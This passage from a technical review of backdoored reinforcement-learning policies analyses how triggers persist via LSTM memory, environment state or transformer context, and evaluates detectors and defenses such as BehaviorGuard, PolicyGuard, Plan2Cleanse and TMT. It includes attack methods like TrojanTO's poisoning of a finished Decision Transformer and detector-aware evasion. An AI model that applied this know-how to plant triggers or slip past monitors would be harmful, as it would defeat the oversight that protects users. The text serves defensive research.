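A trigger can change both the world and a recurrent policy's memory, so comparing triggered with untriggered trials can't separate the two effects. That would require trials that combine the memory from one kind of trial with the world from the other. The invented numbers below show how often each of two robots reaches the attacker's destination.

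| World after step 12 | Memory after step 12 | Robot that remembers | Robot held by its situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered run | Triggered run | 90% | 90% |
| Normal run | Normal run | 5% | 5% |
| Normal run | Triggered run | 88% | 6% |
| Triggered run | Normal run | 7% | 89% |

An ordinary experiment measures only the top two rows, where the robots are identical. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu and colleagues say that an activated backdoor in a single agent often shows up as a sharp drop in return or as persistent target actions. Both robots could show either sign, but clearing the memory would fix only the one that remembers. Someone would have to move the other robot.

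### Tests that could

The tests below are proposals. In the closest published experiment, Yang and colleagues edited LSTM units by hand. In simulation, the tests mostly require saving and reloading the game and the network's memory. The training program for the 2024 StarCraft attack already did this for another purpose.

To find out whether the behavior needs memory, an experimenter can wait until the trigger has gone, then clear the policy's memory and leave the environment unchanged. With an LSTM, this means clearing both the hidden state and the cell state in every layer, since a surviving cell state could restore the record of the trigger at the next step. If the robot returns to its normal route, memory was sustaining the behavior. But a reset also erases everything else stored there, so the robot may fail for unrelated reasons. Resetting the memory at the same step of an untriggered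 run would show how much damage the reset does by itself. Replacing the memory with a copy from an untriggered run would be less disruptive than clearing it.

Copying in the other direction tests whether memory is sufficient. The experimenter runs the same episode twice with the same random seed, shows the sticker in only one run, and copies the memory from that run into the other at step 13. If the second robot now heads for the attacker's destination, the memory alone caused the switch. The copy has to happen early because by step 40 the two robots are in different corridors, and the copied memory would also contain the wrong location for the robot.

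Another test is to restore the world and keep the memory, by putting the robot back where it was at step 11, standing the humanoid up or emptying the queue. In a perfect simulator, this combines a normal world with a triggered memory, just as the copying test does. It requires no access to the network, so a person can carry a real robot back down the corridor while its policy keeps running.

To test for latching, the experimenter overrides the policy's actions while the sticker is visible and for a few steps afterward, driving the robot straight ahead, then hands control back. The robot has seen the sticker, but its position and recent movements are the same as in a normal run. If it turns left at the next fork, it must have remembered the sticker. In the reverse test, the experimenter forces a left turn with no sticker present. If the robot then continues to the attacker's destination, the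 first turn was enough to sustain the behavior.

Another test varies the gap between the trigger and the decision, using a stretch such as a long corridor where both goals call for the same action. The robot then sees the same thing at the fork whether or not there was a sticker, so only its memory can make a difference. If the backdoor succeeds less often as the corridor gets longer, the memory is probably fading. If its success rate stays level, the network may have learned a self-sustaining state. Colorful Memory, an environment Ashcraft and colleagues used in 2025, already has roughly this layout when the trigger is in the starting room. Testing many corridor lengths there would show how long the memory lasts.

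### The grid world: good evidence of memory

The unit edits by Yang and colleagues are a partial version of the copying test, since they changed stored values but not the grid. The agent switched destinations in both directions, so its position can't have determined its goal, at least in those runs. This is stronger evidence of memory than the study's near-perfect success rates.

In one run, a unit's value suddenly dropped and the agent stopped pursuing the attacker's goal. The drop may have acted as an accidental reset, but because nobody intervened in that run, it could also have resulted from the agent's change of course.

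The edited units might still have tracked the agent's heading rather than the trigger. Forcing the agent to keep its original course while the trigger appears would test this.

Yang and colleagues also suggested a monitor that resets the LSTM automatically when its values become abnormal, but they don't report building one. Such a monitor would have a good chance of working in the grid world, because memory seems to be what keeps the agent on the attacker's route.

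### The scheduler: the queue can look like a persistent backdoor

In the cloud-scheduling attack, the agent observes the waiting times at nine of its ten machines. Bad assignments lengthen the queues at those machines, and the longer queues remain when the attack is supposed to stop.

Suppose jobs arrive 20 times a second and the backdoored agent sends seven in a row to one idle machine, where each takes 0.1 seconds to run. When the eighth job arrives, that machine still has 0.35 seconds of work left. If the agent has returned to normal and sends the job to a free, suitable machine, the reward is 1. If it sends the job to the busy machine, the reward is 0.1/0.45, or about 0.22.

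An agent that can see the backlog can avoid it, so its rewards should recover almost at once. This fits Yu and colleagues' plots, in which rewards and response times soon returned to normal. They also found that a second attack soon after the first tended to raise response times further, because the effects of the first hadn't cleared. One would expect this if the agent had stopped misbehaving but the queues remained.

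The backlog is more misleading if it builds up at the tenth machine, whose waiting time the agent can't observe. A fully recovered agent could keep sending jobs there and earning low rewards, and an attack persistence rate based on rewards would count those jobs as part of the attack. The backlog also matters more when the system is busy and few machines are free to switch to.

The queues might even help the agent carry out the attack. In training, one unusually long queue would often mean that the rewards were reversed, so the network could learn to use the waiting times as a record of the trigger and rely less on its own memory. To check this, one could empty every queue three jobs into a seven-job attack and leave the LSTM's state unchanged. If the next four assignments are still bad, the LSTM's memory is sustaining the attack. The test should compare the agent's choice of machine, not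 the response time, with the choice of a clean agent given the same jobs and queues.

### BACKDOORL: a fall may be enough

Memory is hardest to isolate in the two-player games. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, the trigger was an opponent that stood still. In three of the four games, the opponent stood still at the start. In Sumo, where the players must touch for anyone to win, the trigger worked best about 60 steps in.

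An opponent that stands still for the first 25 steps of a race remains behind for some time afterward. The victim can see its opponent's position, so the trigger's effect is still visible after the trigger ends. A policy with little memory could learn to lose whenever its opponent is unusually far back. Other triggers in the study, such as a bent left arm, may have less visible effects after they end.

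The victim's own body is an even bigger problem. In Run to Goal, the trigger lasts nearly half as long as the humanoid losing policy takes to lose. If the victim is already toppling at step 25, it may lose regardless of what its LSTM does next.

Guo and colleagues ran a partial control by testing the losing policy against an opponent that moved at random. Its rewards still fell well below a clean policy's, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything special after the trigger for the victim to lose. However, the difference became clear only after about 40 steps, by which time a humanoid may well be on the ground, so either memory or posture could explain the result. To detect backdoors, they also observe the victim for 50 steps while the opponent does nothing. If standing still is the trigger, it is present throughout those steps.

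A more informative experiment would have the clean winning policy take control of the victim at various points after the trigger. Wang and colleagues already had such a policy, since their script switched between it and the losing one. If the clean policy could still win when it took over at step 30 but could almost never win when it took over at step 40, the LSTM would have to remember the trigger only until about step 40. The earlier estimate of 29 steps of memory for this game is therefore an upper limit.

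The ant games may test memory better than the humanoid games, because a four-legged body is harder to knock over and the losing policy takes much longer to lose. If falling over accounts for much of the effect in the humanoid games, that would help explain why the five-step trigger worked so poorly on ants.

### Can a triggered policy be Markovian?

A Markovian policy needs only the current state to choose its action. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, a defense against backdoors, describe triggered policies this way. They divide the states of the game into two sets that don't overlap, S_normal and S_triggered, and write

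π_Trojan(s) = π_win(s) if s is in S_normal, and π_fail(s) if s is in S_triggered.

One paper says the policy "remains Markovian" because the state includes whether the backdoor is active. *PolicyGuard* (2026) likewise defines a backdoored policy as a function of the current state. The trigger appears in that state either explicitly, like a patch, or implicitly, through an opponent's actions.

Wang and colleagues seem to say the opposite, since they chose an LSTM so that the victim could remember being triggered. Yet Chen and colleagues built their two-player agents with Wang and colleagues' method, *BACKDOORL*.

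Whether the two descriptions agree depends on what counts as the state. If the state is only the physical situation, the division into two sets works when no situation can occur both after a trigger and without one. A humanoid halfway through a deliberate fall might meet that condition. The grid-world agent doesn't, because it can stand in the same cell, surrounded by the same holes, whether or not a trigger has just appeared.

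One can fix this by adding to the state the variable m from the reward-switching method, which is 1 once the trigger has appeared. The formula is then correct by definition. But the agent can't observe m, so it has to use its LSTM to keep a record of whether the trigger has appeared. On this reading, Chen and colleagues describe what the policy is supposed to do, and Wang and colleagues describe how a network can do it.

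The memory could also belong to the attacker. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025), the victim's policy depends only on the current state. The trigger is a machine with a finite set of memory states, which the attacker updates after each new observation. Because the policy itself has no memory, any effect that lasts after the attacker stops intervening must come from changes in the environment.

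Chen and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues' descriptions make different predictions when the network's record of the trigger is wrong. During the false activation in the empty 23×23 grid, for example, m was 0, so the formula predicts that the agent should have gone to the user's corner. If an LSTM forgets a real trigger, the formula wrongly predicts the backdoor behavior. To describe these agents correctly, the state has to include the network's actual hidden and cell states, with any errors they contain. The world and the network's memory together form a Markovian system, but this is true of any recurrent policy.

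Whether the LSTM's memory is kept or reset also matters when searching for triggers by simulating games. Chen and colleagues point out that, by the Markov property, such a search can start from any intermediate state. For a recurrent victim, this is true only if the saved state includes the LSTM's memory. A program that restored the players' physical state but started the LSTM from zero would be running the reset test by accident. If it started just after a trigger, the victim might behave normally. If it started halfway through one, the victim would have no record of the first half.

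Their criterion for humanoids also leaves the cause of lasting behavior open. They accept a trigger as valid if the victim falls. A fall is good evidence that the trigger made the policy fail, but it doesn't show whether the policy would still act to lose if someone stood the victim back up.

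## Detecting the attack while the policy runs

A user who can't find a backdoor by testing a policy might still notice when an attacker activates it. A detector running alongside the policy can check the policy's observations, its behavior or the values inside its network. If the trigger is brief, the observations contain very little evidence of the attack. The behavior and the network's memory can provide evidence for many more steps, but the detector has to recognize it as abnormal.

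### Checking each observation

Some detectors check one input at a time. STRIP, developed for image classifiers, alters an input in several ways and measures how much the model's predictions vary. If they hardly vary, a trigger may be controlling the output.

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector like this recognizes a triggered frame with probability 0.3, independently in each frame. It catches a one-frame trigger 30% of the time. With a ten-frame trigger, it misses every frame with probability 0.7^10, or about 0.03, so it catches the trigger about 97% of the time.

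False alarms add up in the same way. If the detector wrongly flags one clean frame in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 1,000-step episode is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Lowering that chance to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one frame in 100,000. A threshold that strict would probably miss more triggers.

A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second flag. If the detector raises an alarm only after two flags within ten frames, about 0.9% of clean episodes contain a false alarm, and the detector still catches 85% of ten-frame triggers. But it will almost always miss a one-frame trigger, because only one frame contains the trigger.

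In practice, neighboring frames look alike, so a detector's errors on them are not independent. A detector that misses an orange sticker at step 12 will probably miss it at step 13 too. In the extreme case, it catches a ten-frame trigger no more often than a one-frame trigger. False alarms also tend to cluster, so fewer episodes contain one than if the errors were independent. Error rates for single frames are therefore a poor guide to error rates for whole episodes.

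### Why the alarm has to outlast the trigger

The best time to act on a triggered frame is before the policy processes it, because then the trigger never enters the policy's memory. Provable Defense, which Bharti and colleagues published in 2022, projects every observation onto a "safe" subspace learned from clean observations, so it works without identifying suspicious frames. Later tests gave conflicting results on how well it works. Yu and colleagues found that it cut the average score in clean Breakout games from 445 to 212 and increased the time to run 1,000 episodes from about 14 minutes to about 77 minutes. Chen and colleagues, who scored the game on a different scale, measured only a small drop, from 22.9 to 21.5.

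An alarm that clears when the next frame looks clean isn't enough if the policy has already processed the triggered frame. Suppose a backup controller drives the delivery robot only while the alarm is on. It takes over at step 12, when the sticker is visible, and hands control back at step 13 to a policy whose memory contains a record of the sticker.

The alarm could stay on until the episode ends, but a false alarm would then interrupt every remaining step. With an average of one false alarm per 1,000 frames, an alarm that lasts a single frame would interrupt 0.1% of the steps in clean 1,000-step episodes, while one that lasts until the end would interrupt about 37%.

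The cause is also hard to find if the behavior changes some time after the trigger appears. Yang and colleagues compare this delay to a virus's incubation period. If the robot sees the sticker at step 12 and takes a wrong turn at a fork at step 40, someone investigating the turn will naturally look first at what the robot saw at the fork, which doesn't explain the mistake.

With a complete recording of the observations, an investigator could run a copy of the policy on it, replace one earlier frame at a time with an ordinary one, and check whether the action at step 40 changes. For a one-frame trigger, only the replacement at step 12 should make a large difference. If the trigger lasted ten frames and any three were enough to activate the backdoor, replacing a single frame would not reveal the trigger.

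### Waiting for the reward to fall

Detecting a backdoor from the policy's behavior doesn't require knowing what the trigger looks like. In 2022, Guo and colleagues based *PolicyCleanse* on the drop in reward after a backdoored player starts playing to lose. They could reliably tell triggered from normal policies by cumulative reward only after about 40 steps.

An alarm at step 40 would come late. Triggered humanoids lose Run to Goal in about 54 steps and You Shall Not Pass in about 63, so only about 14 or 23 steps would remain to prevent the loss.

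PolicyCleanse avoids this problem by searching for triggers before deployment. It trains an opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect policy's reward. The opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against an ant, then stops. The program then adds up the suspect policy's reward over the next 50 steps. The opponent earns a large bonus if the humanoid falls or the ant's reward is abnormally low.

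For each game, Guo and colleagues tested 50 clean agents and 50 backdoored agents with two-layer LSTMs. A search from a single random starting position often failed to find a trigger. The chance of finding one within 2,000 training iterations was at least 36.6% for humanoids and 11.6% for ants. By combining searches from several starting positions, they classified every agent correctly. A search of 2,500 iterations took about six hours.

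PolicyCleanse also varied how long it observed the suspect agent after the opponent stopped acting. Accuracy improved with longer observation and was best at 50 steps, which the paper attributes to the agent's delayed reaction to the trigger. The method therefore measures what happens after a possible trigger ends, but its score doesn't distinguish the effects of memory from those of a fall.

### Watching for unusual action probabilities

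BehaviorGuard, the 2026 defense by Yu and colleagues, looks for changes in how likely the policy is to choose each action. In clean runs, it records the mean probability μ_k of each action k and the standard deviation σ_k. At step t, if the policy gives action k the probability p_k(t), the drift score is

D(t) = ½ Σ_k [ (p_k(t) − μ_k) / σ_k ]².

(The published formula adds a tiny constant to σ_k to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose a game has four actions, each with a mean probability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 give a score of 0.75. If a backdoor raises one action's probability to 0.97 and leaves 0.01 for each of the others, the score is about 35.

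The score doesn't take the situation into account. For example, if a scheduler is always certain of its choice and sends a tenth of all jobs to each of ten machines, each machine has a mean probability of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Every choice then gets a score of 5, whether the machine is the best or the worst for the job. A backdoor that forces one repeated action should be much easier to detect with this score than one that makes the policy pursue a different goal through ordinary actions.

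While the last five scores are all above the 95th percentile of clean scores, BehaviorGuard replaces each action with probability 0.5. The replacement is the most common action at that time step in clean runs, regardless of what is happening in the game.

Persistent triggered behavior is easier to catch with this rule than an isolated bad action, because it can produce five high scores in a row. But the guard normally can't stop the first four bad actions. In a seven-step attack, like one of those on the cloud scheduler, it could act only on the last three steps and would replace 1.5 of those actions on average. The three-step and four-step attacks on the scheduler would usually end before the guard could act.

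Yu and colleagues tested the defense on Atari agents with patch triggers, two-player agents with the *BACKDOORL* backdoor, and cooperative teams. In You Shall Not Pass, the guard raised the victim's win rate under attack from 18.3% to 47.8%, compared with 48.7% without a trigger. In Breakout, it raised the average score under attack from 33 to 518.

The Breakout result is surprising because the same policy averaged only 445 without a trigger or a guard. Yu and colleagues attribute such gains to "regularization effects," but it isn't obvious why replacing actions without using the ball's position would improve play. It is also unclear how the drift score applies to the *BACKDOORL* players, which control their joints with continuous values instead of choosing from a list of actions. Yu and colleagues list continuous-action policies as future work.

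Calibration on clean runs took about 19 minutes. The guard then added about 18% to the time needed to run 1,000 episodes. Yu and colleagues don't report how many steps it took to detect an attack.

### Watching for unfamiliar combinations of observation and action

*PolicyGuard* (2026) scores the observation and the action together, so it could in principle detect that a scheduler has confidently chosen the wrong machine. It needs no access to the policy's parameters or action probabilities.

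PolicyGuard first collects 20,000 episodes of the suspect policy in a clean environment. For each step, a recurrent network summarizes the episode up to that point. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, learns to predict the final reward from these summaries. PolicyGuard uses that uncertainty, rather than the predicted reward, as its alarm score.

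The uncertainty is low near familiar examples and grows with distance from them. With a single reference example, and leaving out a correction term, the score at distance d is

U = 1 − exp(−d²/γ²),

where γ sets how far one example's influence extends. The score is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at distance γ and 0.98 at 2γ. The full model uses several hundred reference points.

The model was built for complete episodes, but a runtime detector has only the steps taken so far. PolicyGuard completes the current episode by attaching endings from earlier ones, calculates the score with each ending, and averages the middle half of the results. It worked best with more than 64 endings.

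The table compares the two detectors on *BACKDOORL* attacks. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen triggered case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Game | BehaviorGuard, AUC | BehaviorGuard, triggered games caught at 1% false alarms | PolicyGuard, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 0.97 | 90% | 0.77 |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | not reported | not reported | 0.90 |
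| You Shall Not Pass | 0.98 | 92% | 0.90 |
| Sumo (Humans) | 0.96 | 88% | 0.88 |

BehaviorGuard may not be the better detector despite its higher values, because it combines scores from a whole game, while PolicyGuard classifies a single step soon after the attack begins. BehaviorGuard's values also depend on measuring how quickly the distribution of its scores changes. Without that measure, it caught only 45% to 52% of triggered games at the same false-alarm rate.

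On three Atari games, PolicyGuard's average AUC was 0.856, compared with 0.900 for STRIP, which needs the policy's action probabilities. The study also tested hard-coded backdoors, in which a separate program takes over when the trigger appears. On these, STRIP's AUC fell to about 0.48, while PolicyGuard's was 0.868.

PolicyGuard's false alarms would be a problem in practice. Against a newer Atari attack called Q-Inception, it caught 75% to 80% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal ones. At that rate, a normal 200-step game would contain about 20 false alarms. If errors on different steps were independent, waiting for four flags in a row would reduce false alarms in Pong to about one in 10,000 steps, but the detector would flag all of the first four triggered steps only 32% of the time.

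The study measures computing time only relative to other methods. PolicyGuard was about 9% faster than SHINE, a defense that needs the complete episode, and slightly slower than STRIP. PolicyGuard has no built-in response to an alarm, though the study suggests switching to a safe default action.

*PolicyGuard* includes a proof that triggered steps get higher scores on average. The proof assumes, among other things, that triggered steps lie farther from the reference points than normal steps do. It therefore has little bearing on a backdoor that serves the attacker's goal through behavior that resembles normal behavior.

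The study also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and chooses bad actions that get low scores. The victims learned the backdoor only when more than 40% of the training data was poisoned, but then they played worse without the trigger and their detector scores rose well above normal.

### Finding triggers in advance and planning around them

Chen and colleagues (2026) combine a search before deployment with a response at runtime. Their system, Plan2Cleanse, tries sequences of opponent moves in a simulator and measures how much reward the suspect policy loses. It concentrates its search near the moves that have caused the largest losses.

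They tested it on two-player Run to Goal games and on a simulated mobile phone network, where the backdoored policy controls a base station. The network backdoors differed in how readily they responded to a trigger. The table gives the share of 500 random starting conditions in which each method found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes.

| Setting | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
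|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, responsive backdoor | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, moderately responsive | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, rarely responsive | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search found no triggers in clean policies. In the ant game, random moves worked almost as well as PolicyCleanse, so many different movements can apparently activate that backdoor.

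At runtime, Plan2Cleanse checks whether the opponent's current move is close to one that the search found dangerous. If it is, the system generates several alternatives to the policy's next action by adding random noise to the backdoored policy's actions, simulates them, and picks the one with the highest expected reward. The system does not respond to triggers that the search missed.

Against triggered humanoids, replanning raised the win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 47.0% for a clean policy. For ants, replanning achieved a win rate of only 31.3%, while retraining with PolicyCleanse achieved 40.3%. On clean Atari games, the system never intervened, so scores stayed the same.

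The computation needed to correct an action depends on how far ahead the simulator has to run. Each corrected action took about 2,000 simulated steps in the two-player games but only 50 in the phone network, where the average delay was 26 milliseconds. This kind of network control allows a delay of between 10 milliseconds and one second, so 26 milliseconds is short enough for most of that range.

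### Does detection still work after the trigger disappears?

None of the detection rates or win rates above separates the steps after a brief trigger from the steps during it.

PolicyGuard's test is the furthest from a situation where the trigger disappears but the bad behavior continues. Once the backdoor became active, the experimenters kept showing the trigger until the game ended, and they scored only the first four steps. They chose early steps because agents failed only after at least seven bad actions in Atari, or ten in the two-player games. But PolicyGuard's score depends on the observation as well as the action, so it may have risen because the trigger looked unfamiliar. In that case, it could fall when the trigger disappears, even if the agent keeps misbehaving. The detector's recurrent network might retain information about the trigger for a while, but the experimenters didn't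 test this.

BehaviorGuard restored 98% of the performance lost to the Atari attack that shows a patch in each corner in turn and starts the bad actions afterward. But Yu and colleagues don't break down this result by time since the trigger or say whether the agents had recurrent memory. If the agents received the last four frames at once, as Atari agents often do, part of the trigger would have stayed in their input for three decisions after the last patch disappeared.

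Plan2Cleanse's check responds to the opponent's current move and returns control to the original policy once the situation looks normal, which could be too soon. The check changes the policy's actions but not its observations, so an LSTM would still process the whole trigger and could act on it after regaining control. Chen and colleagues hope to prevent this by correcting the policy's behavior before the trigger sequence is complete. The win rates cover whole games, so they don't measure how often early correction worked.

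A more direct test would expose an LSTM policy to a one-step trigger and report each detector's success rate 1, 10 and 50 steps later. Running the same detectors on a clean policy started from the same situations would show whether they were responding to the backdoor or only to the unusual situations it had led to.

### Monitoring the network's memory

In 2019, Yang and colleagues proposed a monitor that would raise an alarm or reset the LSTM when its internal values became abnormal, as those of the step-response units did after the trigger.

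This kind of monitor could give the earliest useful warning of a delayed attack. Between steps 12 and 40, the robot's camera images are clean and its driving is normal, but its memory already contains the record of the sticker. The monitor would have to read the cell state as well as the hidden state, because the record may not show in the hidden state.

The monitor also has many chances to find a stored record, but they are far from independent. If the record is a small change in one cell that falls below the monitor's threshold at step 13, the monitor will probably still miss it at step 30.

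The main difficulty, which Yang and colleagues acknowledged, is that a clean agent may also need long-lived values, for example during a long U-turn. The monitor can learn that these values are normal if the clean runs used for calibration include enough U-turns. Otherwise, it will raise a false alarm when the agent most needs its memory. Widening the normal range to avoid this would also make a backdoor easier to miss.

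Calibration is also limited because a user who suspects the policy usually has no clean copy of it, so she has to calibrate the monitor on the suspect policy's own runs without a trigger. Those runs may include accidental activations like the one in the empty 23×23 grid, and the monitor could then treat pursuit of the attacker's goal as normal.

Some later detectors examine neural activity. Chen and colleagues write that a 2024 method by Vyas and colleagues looks for unusual activation patterns caused by triggers that resemble ordinary observations, and that it requires clean data and access to the network's parameters. A customer who can use the policy only through a remote service would have neither the parameters nor the LSTM's internal values.

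### What a reset costs

Resetting the memory hurts performance only slightly in some tasks but severely in others. After a reset, a recurrent Pong player needs only a couple of new frames to work out which way the ball is moving. In the T-shaped maze that Lambrechts and colleagues used, the agent sees its only cue at the first step. If a reset halfway down the corridor erases that cue, the agent has to guess which way to turn.

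Even rare false alarms matter in such a task. Suppose the corridor takes 200 steps and a monitor wrongly resets the memory on average once every 1,000 steps. The cue then survives to the junction in 82% of episodes. If the agent guesses in the other episodes and is right half the time, its success rate falls from 100% to 91%.

A system could also reset the policy's memory on a fixed schedule, without trying to detect an attack. Resetting it every 50 steps would erase any record of a trigger within 50 steps, but it would also erase useful information. This works well only if the attack requires the policy to remember something for longer than the task does.

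Changing only the suspicious values, as Yang and colleagues did by hand, would do less damage. But they found the units to edit by comparing runs with and without the trigger, and a user who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison.

If the detector can identify the triggered frame, the system could rebuild the memory instead of erasing it. It would save the LSTM's state every few steps and keep the recent observations. After an alarm, it would restore a state saved before the trigger and rerun the network on the later observations, leaving out the suspicious frame. The rebuilt memory would still contain the corridors the robot had taken, but not the sticker. An alarm based on behavior or internal values wouldn't identify the frame, so the system would first have to find it, for example with the replacement test described earlier.

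### Monitoring robot policies built on transformers

*TMT* (2026) applies internal monitoring to the vision-language-action models that control robots. These models convert their input into a sequence of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers, and process it through many layers. The detector needs access to these numbers and to runs without a trigger, but not to examples of the trigger.

It makes two checks each time the robot asks the policy for new actions. One examines the tokens entering the network. A separate network f learns from clean data by receiving a mixture of the tokens X and random noise ε and predicting ε − X. The noise averages zero, so when f receives familiar tokens with no noise added, its best prediction is −X. The alarm score is

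s = ‖X + f(X)‖² / (N · d),

where N is the number of tokens and d is the length of each token's list of numbers. The score should be close to zero for familiar tokens and larger for unfamiliar ones. The network f also receives the average token from the previous request, so it can judge the new input in context.

The other check predicts how the tokens should change between two neighboring layers and measures the largest errors. The detector can choose which pair of layers to watch only after it has caught and confirmed an attack on a familiar task, because it picks the pair where that attack caused the largest deviation from normal. It flags an attack if either check raises an alarm.

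*TMT* sets thresholds from whole runs to keep false alarms from accumulating. For the token check, it takes the highest score in each clean run and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of these scores, plus a safety margin. On familiar tasks, this check should therefore raise a false alarm in no more than about 1% of runs, however many requests each run contains.

The researchers fitted the detector on three simulated household tasks and tested it on other tasks from the same set. They used three attacks:

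| Attack | Trigger | Target behavior | Triggered runs caught | Clean runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch | Failure at the task | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | Physical box | Another goal | 83.43% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | The word "carefully" and a red dot | Opening the gripper | 73.6% | 0% |

The detector had or tied for the highest detection rate among eleven methods on each attack. It also caught every triggered run on a real robot arm, with no false alarms. The 8.57% false-alarm rate suggests that thresholds from clean runs don't always carry over to new tasks. A run counts as caught if the alarm goes off at any point, so these rates don't measure whether the alarm came before the robot opened its gripper.

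The researchers also repaired the policies by training them to take the same action with and without the trigger. Success rates rose to between 92.2% and 95.5% on triggered tasks and changed by no more than 2.2% on clean tasks. This repair was much more effective than fine-tuning on clean games was against *BACKDOORL*, but it requires the user to know the trigger and reproduce it.

In *TMT*'s setup, the policy chooses each short series of actions from the current observation and instruction alone, so it has no memory of earlier requests. Repairing a recurrent policy this way would also require training on steps after the trigger has disappeared.

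## What changes when the policy is a transformer

A recurrent policy has to store a trigger when it appears, because the observation will be gone at the next step. A transformer policy receives a window of past observations each time it chooses an action. While the trigger is in that window, the network can look it up without having stored it.

### A trigger in a 20-step window

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer to control an agent by predicting the next action in recorded episodes. For each of the last K steps, the network receives the state, the action and the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come. In training, this number comes from the recording. When the agent is running, the user sets a target return at the start, and the program subtracts each reward the agent earns. The researchers used a K of 50 for Pong and 30 for the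 other Atari games they tested.

Suppose the delivery robot has a Decision Transformer with K = 20 and sees the orange sticker only at step 12. At step t, the context window covers steps t − 19 to t, so the sticker stays in the window through step 31 and drops out at step 32, when the window covers steps 13 to 32. In general, a one-step trigger stays in the input for K decisions, K − 1 of them after it has disappeared from view.

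The network finds the sticker through attention. It computes a query q for the current position, and a key k and a value v for each token in the window. It then averages the values with the weights

w_j = exp(q · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m).

When the robot chooses an action, the window holds 59 tokens: 20 returns-to-go, 20 states and 19 past actions. Suppose, for illustration, that the sticker's token scores 6 and every other token scores 0. The sticker then gets a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 58), or about 0.87. This weight can be as high at step 31 as at step 13, but it drops to zero at step 32 because the sticker's token has left the window. An LSTM's record of the sticker usually fades gradually and has no fixed step at which it disappears.

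The Decision Transformer recomputes everything at each step from the raw contents of its window, so no internal values carry over from earlier steps. It is in effect a memoryless policy whose single observation spans 20 steps, just as the Deep Q-Network's spans four frames.

### What could outlast the window

The robot's own actions could keep the target behavior going. If it has followed the attacker's route since step 12, all 19 past actions in its window at step 32 belong to that route. A network trained to continue recorded sequences may well continue this one. Each new action enters the window as an old one drops out, so the pattern could go on indefinitely. Swamy and colleagues saw this kind of latching in imitation learners that had no backdoor.

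An attacker could also train the network to continue the target behavior after the trigger has left the window. Suppose the recordings show the behavior for 40 steps after the trigger, from step 13 to step 52. The trigger is in the window for the first 19 of those actions. For the other 21, the network has to predict the action from what has happened since the trigger, including its own earlier actions. False activations would again be a risk.

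The return-to-go can carry a trace too. Its current value depends on every reward since the start of the episode, so the trace can remain after the trigger is gone. Suppose the user asks for 1,000 points and the robot normally earns one point per step. After 31 normal steps, the return-to-go is 969. If the trigger makes the robot earn nothing from step 12 to step 31, the return-to-go is 989 instead, and it stays 20 points too high even if the robot then earns normal rewards. But a robot that lost 20 points by getting stuck behind a door would have the same return-to-go, so the number is a poor record of the trigger. In a task that gives reward only at the end, the return-to-go carries no trace.

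Some transformers also carry internal values forward. Transformer-XL, originally a language model, caches the activations its layers computed for earlier tokens and uses them when processing later ones. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto et al., 2019) introduced GTrXL, a version for agents. According to *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021), GTrXL modifies the main building block of Transformer-XL.

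Caching lets information travel further than one window, but each jump uses up a layer. Suppose every layer can read the layer below it from up to 20 steps back:

- At step 32, layer 1 reads the sticker from step 12.
- At step 52, layer 2 reads what layer 1 computed at step 32.
- At step 72, layer 3 reads what layer 2 computed at step 52.

A three-layer network could therefore respond to the sticker 60 steps later, and a twelve-layer network 240 steps later. The limit is roughly the number of layers times the window length. A recurrent network has no such limit, because its state can feed back into itself any number of times.

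GTrXL outperformed LSTMs on several sets of tasks, some of which need memory, while ordinary transformers were often too unstable to learn. Its design lets it start training as a nearly memoryless policy. Like an LSTM whose forget gates start near 0.5, it has to learn to use older information, and an attacker would have to design training that encourages this. The evidence for GTrXL's memory comes from agents without backdoors.

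| What sustains the behavior | How long it could last | Evidence from backdoored policies |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger still in the window | K − 1 steps after the trigger | Tested up to 15 steps |
| Past target actions in the window | No fixed limit | None, inferred |
| Changed return-to-go | Rest of the episode | None, inferred |
| Cached activations | About layers × window | None, inferred |
| Changed posture or surroundings | As long as the change lasts | Strong but indirect, from memoryless policies |

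An experimenter could tell some of these explanations apart more easily in a transformer than in an LSTM, because the window holds the history in a readable form. At step 20, she could replace only the image from step 12 with an ordinary one. If the robot returns to its normal route, it was still reading the trigger from the window. To test for latching, she could keep the image and replace the actions since step 12 with normal ones.

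A defender who has identified a suspicious frame could delete it from the window in the same way, without rebuilding the policy's memory. But the window would still contain the actions the robot has taken since that frame, and these might be enough to keep the robot on the attacker's route.

### A backdoor added to a finished model

TrojanTO, an attack by Dai and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on backdoors in transformer policies. They attacked the Decision Transformer and two related designs. The Graph Decision Transformer treats the input as a graph of causal links, and the Decision ConvFormer replaces attention with filters that combine neighboring steps. The six simulated tasks included making robots run, navigating a maze, working in a kitchen and turning a pen with a robotic hand.

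The attacker starts with a finished model and ten recorded episodes, about 0.3% of the average training dataset. An attacker could collect these while appearing to run a routine test of the model. The attacker keeps only the longer episodes, assuming these show successful behavior, and makes two copies of each training batch. In one copy, the attacker adds the trigger to a single step and trains the model to produce the target action there. The attacker leaves the other copy clean so the model keeps its normal skills.

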